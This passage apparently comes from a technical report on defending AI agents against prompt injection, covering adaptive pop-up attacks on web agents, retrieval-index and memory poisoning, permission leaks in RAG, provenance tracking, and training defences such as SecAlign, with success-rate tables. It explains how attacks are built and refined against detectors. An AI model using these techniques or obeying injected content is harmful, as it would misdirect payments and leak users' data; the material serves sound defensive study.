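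These results apply to probes for harmful prompts. Most of the large shifts came from replacing a base model with an instruction-trained one, which few companies would do to a running agent. Among the nine updates in the second half of the study, two doubled the false positive rate and one cut it by more than half. A separate text classifier doesn't depend on the agent's model, so its scores stay the same when that model changes. Its threshold needs to be rechecked when the vendor replaces the classifier.

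### Pop-ups refined against the defence

Biswas's paraphrasing attacker used only the detector's score. An adaptive attacker who knows how the defence works can do more. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such attackers bypassed twelve defences for text. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published AdaptiveVPI, a similar test for agents that use websites. It covers computer-use agents, which receive a screenshot and choose where to click, and browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

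The attack is a pop-up on an ordinary website. While the agent is working on a user's request, such as finding the cheapest hotel in New York, the pop-up prompts it to prove it is human, sign in again or allow notifications. Nothing in the visible text is malicious. The button's destination, which appears in the page's code but not in the screenshot, is a file download or an attacker-controlled page. Zhang and colleagues combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three attacker goals into 180 pages for each type of agent, 360 in all. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the file, typed anything into the attacker's sign-in form or granted the permission before a defence intervened.

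A language model then refined the pages against each defence. It received a description of how the defence worked and, after each attempt, the defence's feedback. It could rewrite the pop-up's short text and change the background, but it could not change the user's task or the button's destination. It had at most ten rounds, including the trial of the original page. Zhang and colleagues ran each selected page three more times to measure its success.

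The refined attacks succeeded in an average of 91.87% of runs against defended computer-use agents and 91.99% against defended browser-use agents. These averages cover ten defences for computer-use agents and eleven for browser-use agents, including content detectors, warnings added to the agent's prompt and a check on proposed actions. Against the content detectors alone, the attacks' average success rates were about 93% and 92%, so the other defences do not explain the high overall averages.

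| Content detector | Browser-use, original pages | Browser-use, refined pages | Computer-use, original pages | Computer-use, refined pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B, a model trained to classify web pages | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| General image model asked to find injections | 89.3% | 95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| SnapGuard, which measures image features and reads on-screen text | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |

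Most of the detectors had hardly reduced the success of the original pages, so ten rounds of refinement had little defence to break, although the averages alone do not show this. Refinement raised some success rates above those of the original pages against undefended agents, probably because the optimiser also found pop-ups that persuaded the agent more often.

SnapGuard is the clearest case of a defence that seemed effective until someone designed an attack against it. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the page's visual complexity, on which the attackers' plain pages scored low. That measure has little to do with whether a page contains an injection. The attacker could put a busy screenshot of the real website behind the form, which may explain much of the increase in missed attacks.

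The attacks also worked on other models. Zhang and colleagues refined every page against an agent running Qwen3-VL-8B, then tried the successful pages on agents running Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Average success stayed between 84% and 95%, so an attacker could develop a page against one agent and use it on another. All three models are fairly small and open, and larger ones might resist more of these pop-ups, but a determined attacker could also refine the pages for more than ten rounds.

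Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell to 0% for both types of agent, but false alarms increased. On pages with the same layout and a legitimate notice, they rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and to 76.7% for browser-use agents. On harmless pop-ups from an older test suite, they rose from zero to more than 40%. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The 0% rate also appears to have been measured on the original attack pages, without refining them further against the retrained detector, so it does not show that the detector would withstand an adaptive attacker.

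A detector probably can't distinguish these attacks from legitimate pop-ups by appearance, because they look the same. The button's destination is better evidence. A simple rule could compare it with the website's address, although many legitimate sites send users elsewhere to sign in.

### What detectors catch cheaply

Many attackers copy an attack that worked for someone else and send it to thousands of companies without adapting it, and detectors are good at recognising copies. Munirathinam ran the pattern-matching part of his own open-source tool on 8,276 attacks from three academic test suites. It caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions and about 99% of those that tried to steal data, but between 35% and 45% of subtle instructions without such telltale words. Pattern matching needs no language model and runs very quickly, so a company can apply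 it to everything that comes in.

Before any retraining, WARD-2B also cut the success rate of download attacks on computer-use agents from 83% to zero on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their malicious purpose. The difference between this result and the 91.5% in AdaptiveVPI is largely because the attackers in AdaptiveVPI hid their purpose.

This kind of protection lasts only while attackers don't study the detector. Munirathinam built another detector that compares text with known attacks and allows for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of the 20 once the attacker knew which synonyms it recognised.

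For the accounts-payable agent, a lightweight scan has a good chance of catching the request for the company's ledger written in white text, especially if the parser reports that the text was hidden. A clerk still has to check the change of bank account by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

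## Retrieval and memory

An invoice that passes the scanner can end up in the company's document store, which the agent searches when it needs a contract or an old email. It can also end up in the agent's memory, the notes the agent writes for its own later use. Text retrieved from either store enters the model's context alongside the clerk's request, sometimes months after the scan.

### How the agent finds a document

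Many agents search by meaning instead of exact words, and the model then writes its answer from the passages found. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) divides the process into chunking, embedding, ranking and generation. Chunking cuts each document into short passages, so that a search can return one clause of a contract instead of the whole contract. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The index stores the vectors with their passages.

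When the agent looks up the supplier's payment terms, the same embedding model converts the query into a vector *q*. A common measure of how close the query is to a passage *d* is cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. Comparing a query with millions of vectors one at a time is slow, so large indexes use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only a promising part of the index and occasionally misses a close match.

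The score reflects only how close the subjects are. A confidential memo about the supplier or a forgery can score as high as the supplier's contract. The company therefore needs separate controls on who may read each passage and who can add one.

### Permissions before the model reads

Suppose the company's lawyers suspect the supplier of fraud and keep a memo about it in a restricted folder. The indexing software can read every folder, so it indexes the memo. A clerk who cannot open that folder asks the agent to summarise the company's dealings with the supplier. The search returns the memo among its top passages, and the summary mentions that payments may stop because of a fraud inquiry. Dehghantanha compares this failure to an old web flaw called insecure direct object reference, in which a site returns any record a visitor requests without checking whether the visitor may see it.

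*Securing the Agent* (2026) measured leaks between customers who shared an index. Without permission checks, 52% of queries returned another customer's text. The test used artificial vectors that made the customers' documents very similar, so an index whose customers write about different subjects would probably leak less often.

According to *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026), companies commonly label each passage with its permissions and filter on the labels, keep a separate index for each group, or enforce the rules in a gateway outside the database. If they filter, the timing matters. The database can apply the filter during the search, so only permitted passages are ranked, or the software can search everything and discard forbidden passages afterwards.

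The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) describes late checks as far riskier. It cites a result by Namboothiri in which filtering after the search exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In *Securing the Agent*, however, the same order exposed none. The two tests may have counted exposure at different points. A late filter can still protect the memo if it finishes before the software builds the prompt, but once the memo is in the context, the model can use it.

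Late filtering also makes the search worse. In *Securing the Agent*, it returned all the relevant passages in the top five results when the index held 100 passages, but only 0.2% of them when the index held 50,000. Other customers' passages took nearly all the top places in the larger index, and the filter then removed them. Databases that filter during the search avoid this loss. A separate index for each role also avoids it, but Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) point out in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* that a passage ten roles may read then takes up ten times the space. They recommend separate indexes for queries with narrow access and a shared, filtered index for those with broad access.

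Checking the agent's answer is a poor substitute for either method. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports an experiment with documents that a model could read but was not allowed to quote. Without controls, models copied long passages word for word in 64% to 89% of cases. A guard that deleted any eight-word sequence from the source reduced this to zero. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, because the model could restate them in other words. The guard would also let through the clerk's summary of the fraud memo.

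Permissions should come from the original files. In another study the survey cites, a filter that used AI to infer what each role should see was right 85% of the time and did slightly worse than a simple fixed filter. The index also has to update its permission labels when access changes, since a clerk who lost access to a folder yesterday may otherwise still be able to search its contents.

Correct labels don't prevent every leak. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model can combine harmless fragments from several documents and infer something sensitive. For example, the clerk may be allowed to see both that payments to the supplier now need a director's signature and that the lawyers have requested its old invoices. The review recommends a second check on individual names and facts before retrieved text reaches the model, but someone would have to anticipate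 which combinations reveal something sensitive.

### Planting a passage in the index

Permissions don't help when the attacker wrote a document that the clerk is allowed to read. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the standard retrieval process doesn't track who wrote a document, which version the index holds or whether anyone changed it later. A company has to add those records itself. If it indexes incoming email automatically, anyone who knows the address can add a passage to the index.

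In index poisoning, an attacker plants a passage to change the answer to a particular question. The passage must first rank among the top *k* results, and repeating the likely wording of the question helps it do so. It must then lead the model to the attacker's answer, even if the search also returns genuine passages.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the founding experiment on poisoning retrieval databases. For each target question, the attackers added five texts to a database of millions, and the model gave their chosen answer 90% of the time. The database's size offered little protection because the model reads only the top results, and five high-ranking texts can fill a list of five. The study treated the attack as an optimisation problem and solved it both for attackers who know the retrieval system's details and for those who don't.

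*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a more direct way to counter the genuine passages. The planted text mentions the correct answer and dismisses it as outdated, which gives the model a reason to disregard any honest source that disagrees. The first version joined the question, the correct answer and the false one, and it failed when someone asked a related question. In the second version, a language model wrote the false claim as a coherent passage that could also affect answers to related questions. A forged notice of changed bank details suits this attack well, because an honest notice would also tell the reader to disregard the old account number.

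Defenders can screen documents before indexing them, re-rank or separate suspicious passages during retrieval, or have the model answer from several passages independently and compare the answers. Some comparison methods come with a mathematical guarantee that holds as long as the attacker controls no more than a fixed number of passages. This condition is hard to meet when the agent is looking up a bank account number, since a company may hold only one contract that gives it.

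Screening has the weakness described in the previous section. According to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event*, adaptive attacks such as PoisonedRAG-W have made document detectors miss up to about 96% of poisoned texts. Published results look better than this because few studies test against attackers who can send several queries and adapt to the responses. Of the 118 studies of RAG protection in the survey, 108 reported an improvement, but only 11 included such an attacker.

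### How a memory outlasts the attack

An agent's memory goes through four stages: writing, storage, recall and deletion. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the first three in two equations:

$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U,\mathcal{M}), \qquad y = G\big(U',\,R(U',\mathcal{M}')\big)$$

In the first session, the user makes a request *U*, which includes any attached documents, and the process *W* decides which new notes to add to the memory *M*. In a later session, the user makes a new request, *U′*. The recall process *R* selects notes from the enlarged memory, and the model *G* produces the response *y*. The attacker needs to influence only the attachment in the first session and needs no access to the later session.

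Some assistants write notes by calling a memory tool during the conversation. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to save. That program may run later, when a check on the live conversation can no longer stop it. To recall notes, some systems place every note in the context, and others search for relevant notes much as they search documents.

Deleting malicious information is difficult because the agent may have copied it elsewhere. If the company deletes the malicious email, the agent's note about the new bank account remains. If someone also deletes the note, a supplier summary that the agent wrote from it may still contain the account number. An investigator who examines a wrong payment in March may see only that the agent read its notes and paid the account listed there, with no trace of January's email in that session.

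An attacker can poison an agent's memory through queries alone. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, in which an ordinary user attacks an agent that shares one memory among its users. The agent saves past requests and its reasoning as examples for later tasks. The attacker adds a hint to a request, which leads the agent to write reasoning steps that connect a victim's likely question to the attacker's goal. The attacker then repeats the request with progressively shorter hints, until the saved record looks like a normal request followed by the agent's own reasoning. When another user asks a similar question, the agent can retrieve that record and follow the same steps.

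Pulipaka and colleagues tested attacks delivered through documents on models from the first half of 2026. They paired 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories for the assistant to save. A language model developed a reusable attack and revised it after each round of failures. In separate tests, they placed false memories in the memory store and measured whether the assistant recalled and acted on them in a new session. The table covers assistants that write their own notes. The last column gives the share of related tasks in which an agent acted on a false memory once it was in the context.

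| Model | Stored a false preference or belief | Stored a false rule for the agent's actions | Acted on the false rule after recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at refusing to store false rules, but it still acted on most of the ones it recalled. When another model selected the relevant notes, it returned the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. This helps an attacker, because a false note about a supplier's bank account is likely to be recalled when the agent is about to pay that supplier.

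The researchers also attacked live products through their web interfaces. They stored false memories in ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4) and Claude (running Sonnet 4.6) in 24 of 25 attempts each, and in Kimi in 22 of 25. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results confirm that these attacks carry over to real products but overstate how often a new attack would succeed.

Telling models not to save memories from documents helped some more than others. An automatically optimised instruction of this kind reduced the storage of false preferences to 6.2% on Kimi K2.6, but an attacker who revised the attack to counter it raised the rate to 64.6%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate stayed at zero under the same attack. A company that changes models would therefore need to repeat the test.

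### False statements that contain no instruction

These attacks use instructions to make an assistant save something, so a detector has some chance of spotting them. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted false facts without any instructions. The experiment used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a test of how well assistants remember long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that repeated the question's wording and gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong number of music playlists. Nobody refined the texts to make them more effective. The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store. A false memory ranked first for every question, and the assistant's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

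Karunanidhi tested Aegis, a memory system made by his own company. It screens each new memory in four stages, the last of which uses a language model as a classifier. The screening rejected none of the 360 memories. In a separate test, the full pipeline detected ordinary attacks reasonably well, catching 83% of indirect injections and flagging 3.5% of harmless sentences filled with suspicious words. But a false count of playlists looks just like a true one, so the system could reject it only if it already knew the right number.

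Aegis also ranks memories partly by provenance, the record of where each one came from. Its score adds the similarity to the query, multiplied by a weight *w*ₛ, to a trust value multiplied by *w*ₜ, along with some smaller terms. The trust value is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages. An untrusted memory therefore outranks a trusted one, other things being equal, if its advantage in similarity is greater than

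$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin is 0.175. The false memories gained 0.32 in similarity just by repeating the question's words, so the defence had almost no effect and accuracy was 31.7%. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy to 47.5%.

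The new weights sharply reduced accuracy when genuine evidence was marked as untrusted. Karunanidhi tested this by removing the false memories and labelling the genuine evidence as if it had arrived by email. The ranking excluded the evidence for every question, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, although the assistant usually declined to answer instead of inventing something. In a more favourable test, where the untrusted content was mostly harmless but irrelevant, the same weights raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70%. Part of that gain came from removing the irrelevant material.

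Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because any penalty large enough to stop the attacker would also exclude useful outside content. He measured only two settings with one embedding model, so his claim about the settings in between is based on arithmetic. He suggests limiting the share of retrieved text that can come from untrusted sources, but has not built this. Such a limit might help when many memories are relevant to a question, but it would do little if the agent has only one note about a supplier's new account.

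The accounts-payable agent resembles the test in which the evidence was untrusted. Invoice numbers, amounts and delivery dates all come from outsiders, and the agent needs them to do its job. The company can let the agent read outside content while restricting which actions that content may justify.

### Approval, expiry and separation

The simplest way to control what the agent writes to memory is to have a person approve each note. If a note would change an account number, a useful approval request would show the old number, the new one and the email the new one came from. Clerks asked to approve every note would soon do so without reading, so the company should require approval only for notes that could affect payments, recipients or permissions.

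Approvals can also become distorted in memory. An agent might record a director's consent to one payment as consent to all payments to that supplier. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested a filter that keeps a record of permission only if it cites messages from someone entitled to grant it. The filter removed most false permissions that came from the wrong person. The study then examined 30 cases that passed the filter but were still wrong. In these cases the right person had granted something, but the agent had recorded its meaning or current status incorrectly. The agent took an unauthorised action in 58 of 60 runs, compared with none when its memory was accurate.

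Expiry limits how long a false note can cause harm. If notes derived from outside content expire after three weeks, a false account number from January's invoice will be gone when February's arrives, although the company will also lose accurate notes of the same kind. The expiry date has to be based on the original source. Otherwise the agent could copy the old number into a new summary, which would last another three weeks.

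Separating users' memories protects private information and prevents attacks like MINJA, in which one user poisons another's memory. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) compared memory systems that checked permissions before ranking with one that searched everything. The unrestricted search put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 contexts, while the systems that checked first put none into 200,000. They also retrieved more of the information that users were entitled to see, because forbidden items did not take up places in the results. Filtering after ranking did equally well, but each test history had only eight distracting items and the filter could examine 20, so the test avoided the crowding that made late filtering fail in the larger index. Separation does not stop the false supplier note, because the note enters through the accounts department's own agent and stays in that agent's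 memory.

### MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a system that traces each note to its sources and checks them when the agent attempts a sensitive action. It has six parts:

1. **Metadata.** Each note carries the identity of its writer, its trust level, the notes it came from (its parents) and hashes, short digital fingerprints, of the source and context. The trust levels are 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted material, 2 for derived from untrusted material and 3 for external.
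2. **Signatures.** The writer signs the note with a private key. Anyone who changes the text or trust level without that key invalidates the signature.
3. **A log.** The system adds a hash of each note to a log in which any later change is detectable. Deletion adds a "tombstone", an entry that names the deleted note and gives the reason, and leaves the original log entry in place. An attacker therefore can't quietly remove the evidence.
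4. **Lineage.** When the agent writes a note, the system links it to the notes that were in the context. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new note.
5. **Recall.** The system discards any note with an invalid signature or log entry and attaches a trust label to the rest.
6. **A gate.** Before a sensitive tool call, software checks which notes supplied its arguments, such as the payee or amount, and whether those sources have the authority to do so.

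The fourth part spreads distrust from one note to the next. For a new note *c* with parents *P*, the rule is

$$\mathrm{trust}(c)=\max_{p\in P}\;\mathbf{1}[w(p,c)>\tau]\cdot \mathrm{trust}(p)$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 when the weight of the link exceeds a threshold *τ*, and 0 otherwise. Higher numbers mean less trust, so the new note gets the highest level among the parents whose link weights exceed *τ*. If the agent reads an external invoice at level 3 and writes a note from it with a link weight of 1, the note also gets level 3. A summary written from that note a month later gets the same level. A signature alone would not reveal the untrusted source, because the agent did write both texts.

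The simplest way to set the weights is to give every parent a weight of 1. This takes little computation but treats everything in the context as an influence. Another option is to ask a second language model to estimate each parent's influence, but the external label can disappear over several steps. If the estimates start at 0.9 and fall by 30% each time, the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth note loses its external label and becomes trusted. Raising the threshold weakens the defence because notes lose the label sooner.

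The gate can allow a call, refuse it, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again. It can also replace a single argument with a value from an authorised source. For example, a rule might allow the payee to come from a trusted bill or a new user request, but not from an outside document in the context.

Ouyang and Hou first tested MemLineage with scripted attacks and no live model. Signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. These results confirm that the rules work as designed, but they don't measure how real models or attackers behave. In a live test, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in another. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Because the sample is small, the true rate with MemLineage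 could be as high as 16%.

MemLineage was also tested on six AgentDojo banking cases, using an agent deliberately set up to trust instructions in tool results. All six attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent completed only two of the six user tasks when the malicious calls were refused, but four when the attacker's values were replaced with authorised ones. The authorised values came from the test suite's answers, so a company would have to build reliable sources for them before it could expect the same result.

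The processing adds little time. Writing a note took about 0.21 milliseconds and checking eight recalled notes took about 0.72, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a typical model call. Using a second model to estimate influence adds another model call for every note. Labelling each source correctly and deciding which sources may set which arguments is harder.

Checking the individual arguments of a sensitive action preserves more useful work than blocking the action whenever its context contains outside text. In 13 scripted tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, blanket blocking allowed none to finish. Checking the arguments allowed nine to finish and kept out the attacker's values in all 13.

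By default, MemLineage treats a note with no recorded parents as trusted. If the agent's software fails to record that a note came from an invoice, the gate will allow the payment. An attacker may also be able to lower the invoice's estimated influence below the threshold. A strict setting closes the first gap by refusing sensitive actions that rely on notes without parents, but it also blocks reminders that a user saved directly until the user confirms them. Karunanidhi cites work by Louck on related ways to disguise a source, such as having a trusted tool repeat the attacker's text or planting several documents that seem to confirm one another.

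### The false bank-account note

Suppose the invoice contains one sentence giving a new bank account for the supplier, with no hidden text and no instruction to the agent. The detector passes it, and the agent saves the account number in a note. The next month, a search for the supplier's payment details returns that note first because it closely matches the query.

Under MemLineage's rules, the note keeps the invoice's external label and can't set the payee, if the software recorded the link between them. The company also has to decide which documents count as authorised. In Ouyang and Hou's banking tests, a trusted bill could supply the account number, but in accounts payable the attacker sends the bill. The number should therefore come from a supplier record that only named employees can change. If the supplier really has changed banks, the payment waits until someone calls to confirm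 the change. If an employee copies the number from the agent's note into the supplier record without calling, the false account becomes authorised.

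## Assembling the prompt

After an invoice passes the scanner, the agent's software inserts the invoice's text into the prompt. The software can still distinguish the company's words from the supplier's. The model can use that distinction only if the software marks it in the token sequence and the model has been trained to act on it.

### Where the invoice lands

A program called a chat template joins the parts of the prompt. It puts a marker before each part to show its role, such as system, user, assistant or tool. When the accounts-payable agent has just opened a supplier's email, a typical prompt has this order:

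| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it | Usual role label |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company | System |
| Tool descriptions | The company or each tool's maker | System |
| Earlier messages | The clerk and the agent | User and assistant |
| Supplier notes and contract | The agent and the supplier | Whichever the developer chose |
| Request to process today's invoices | The clerk | User |
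| Call to the email tool | The agent | Assistant |
| The email and the invoice's text, hidden lines included | The supplier | Tool |
| Marker that opens the agent's next turn | The template | Assistant |

Developers order the parts of a prompt differently. In this prompt, the hidden lines come after the clerk's request and just before the model's output.

Ordinary software assigns the role labels, and it can stop a supplier from forging one by using special tokens that typed characters never produce. The model learns during training how much weight to give each label. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), developers deliberately train models to favour the more privileged roles, and ordinary training conversations reinforce this tendency because the model's replies in them nearly always follow the system message. Text with too privileged a label therefore gains influence. If the developer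 loads supplier notes into the system message, the model will tend to rely on a false account number there more than on one in a tool result. *When Context Gets Root* also cites an attack called ChatInject, which imitates the template's markers inside a tool's output to make the text look more privileged.

### Delimiters, spotlighting and repeated requests

A developer can add further marks without changing the model. The simplest are delimiters, strings of characters placed before and after the invoice, with an instruction in the system message to treat everything between them as data. Software can guarantee that the delimiters are present, and it can generate new ones for each request so that a supplier cannot guess the closing string and appear to end the data early. Whether the model follows the instruction depends on its training.

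Delimiters appear only at the start and end of a document, so much of a long document is far from either one. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines and colleagues, 2024) groups delimiters with two stronger methods under the name spotlighting. Marking spreads a signal through the whole text, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character. Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as Base64, which represents it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. An instruction hidden in an invoice, for example, then never appears in the prompt in plain words, and the model has to decode the invoice to read it. Less capable models can make mistakes in decoding, which is a serious drawback when the text contains account numbers. Hines and colleagues found in experiments that spotlighting significantly reduced attack success. Microsoft uses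 it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

Google tested a defence on Gemini that inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack text, which made the model less likely to recognise the text as an instruction. The model had not learned to tell where the text came from, so the researchers expected the method to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

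Another method repeats the clerk's request after the invoice, so that the last instruction before the model writes comes from the user. Software can guarantee that the request is repeated there, but the method still relies on the model's learned tendency to follow recent text. In an agent, the software has to repeat the request after every tool result, because otherwise the new result would be the most recent text.

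### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. The role labels stay the same, but the training changes how the model responds to them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says the 2024 method trained GPT-3.5 to follow three levels of authority, using artificial examples of conflict. Methods published between the two papers used at most four levels. The 2026 method uses five and takes the severity of a violation into account, so a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules counts as worse than a violation lower in the hierarchy.

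An instruction hierarchy is less reliable than the operating-system privileges it is compared to. A processor blocks every privileged command from an ordinary program, but a model only learns from training examples to favor higher-ranked instructions, so it may still follow a lower-ranked one.

Developers now also train models on examples from automated attackers. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on injections that its own attack system had generated, with the correct response to the user's request as the target. SecurityWeek reported that one attack, which revised its text after each failure, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email test and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Those models are long out of date, but developers still use the method. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an attacker model described in *GPT-Red* (2026).

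Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers retrained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each on the output of a different attack tool. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The copy trained on the larger set did worse against attacks that neither copy had seen. At worst, attackers hijacked 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The sample is small, and the researchers had chosen tasks that simple attacks could already break, but three of their four set-ups showed the same pattern. They attribute the result partly to repetition, because a tool that finds a trick tends to reuse it in different words.

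The researchers then built PIPETTE, which rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, although attackers who kept revising their attacks succeeded more often. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%.

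### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (2024) comes close to Willison's idea of parameterised prompts by changing both the software and the model. A front end takes the instruction and the data separately and joins them with reserved delimiters. It also deletes any copy of those delimiters from the data, so whoever supplies the data cannot forge one. The model still receives one sequence, but it has been trained on examples that have injected instructions in the data section and answers that do not follow them.

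*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the front end and changes the training. It takes an ordinary example, such as a request for a Python function, and adds an unrelated question to the data. Each example pairs a preferred answer, the function, with a rejected one that answers the added question. In 10% of examples, the added text also makes it look as if the model has finished the first task. A program can generate all of this by joining strings, with no human labelling.

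For an injected prompt *x*, with preferred answer *y*₊ and rejected answer *y*₋, the training penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *π*θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, *π*ref is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, *β* sets the strength of the comparison, and *σ* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected answer less likely than at the start. The rejected answer's probability need not reach zero, and the formula covers only the prompts in the training set.

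In early results, StruQ reduced the success of handwritten attacks to nearly 0%, according to *May I have your Attention?* (2025). SecAlign did the same and also stopped almost all attacks generated by GCG, a program that searches for strings of text that make the answer the attacker wants more likely. The same paper broke defences of this kind with attacks designed around the model's internal structure.

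*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapted the method for agents. It varies the position of the injection and uses the starting model's own answers as training targets, so that training changes little except the response to injections. The resulting model needs no extra computation when it runs. A company can train an open model this way, but must rely on the developer's training for a hosted one. With either model, it can add delimiters, spotlighting and repeated requests to the prompt.

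### When the attack looks like part of the task

All these methods help a model choose between the user's instruction and a conflicting one, so an attacker benefits from avoiding any conflict. When the clerk asks the agent to process an invoice, the supplier's text might claim, without giving any command, that the attacker's step must happen before the invoice can be paid.

The agent needs facts from invoices to do its job, so it can't ignore every claim in them. The honest claims and the false one have the same role label and spotlighting marks, which show that a supplier wrote the text but not whether it is true. PIPETTE's check on whether an action serves the user's request addresses the problem more directly, but it is another learned judgement, and the attacker has written the text to pass it.

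OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes attacks on Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces user approval requests with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. He set up a website so that the agent's own attempts to complete an ordinary request led to the harmful result, without giving the model any harmful instruction.

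### Resistance figures from developers

Developers publish injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Many of these tests use attacks collected by Gray Swan, an AI safety company that runs public competitions. In one competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that every model failed at least once. Their paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Gray Swan's benchmarks replay saved attacks, which skilled people wrote but nobody adapts to the model being tested.

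OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for that benchmark and for GPT-Red. Reports on Anthropic's cards include Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and articles by TechFeed and VentureBeat. The Gemini 4 figure comes from Gray Swan's public tracker, not Google, and appears in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The table shows OpenAI's defence rates converted to attack success rates.

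| Model | Test | Attempts | Outside safeguards | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Average per attack | Not stated | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | 1 | Not stated | 0.2% | Schneier on Security, TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% | Schneier on Security, TechFeed |
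| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Not stated | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Rate per attempt | Off | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Rate per attempt | On | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
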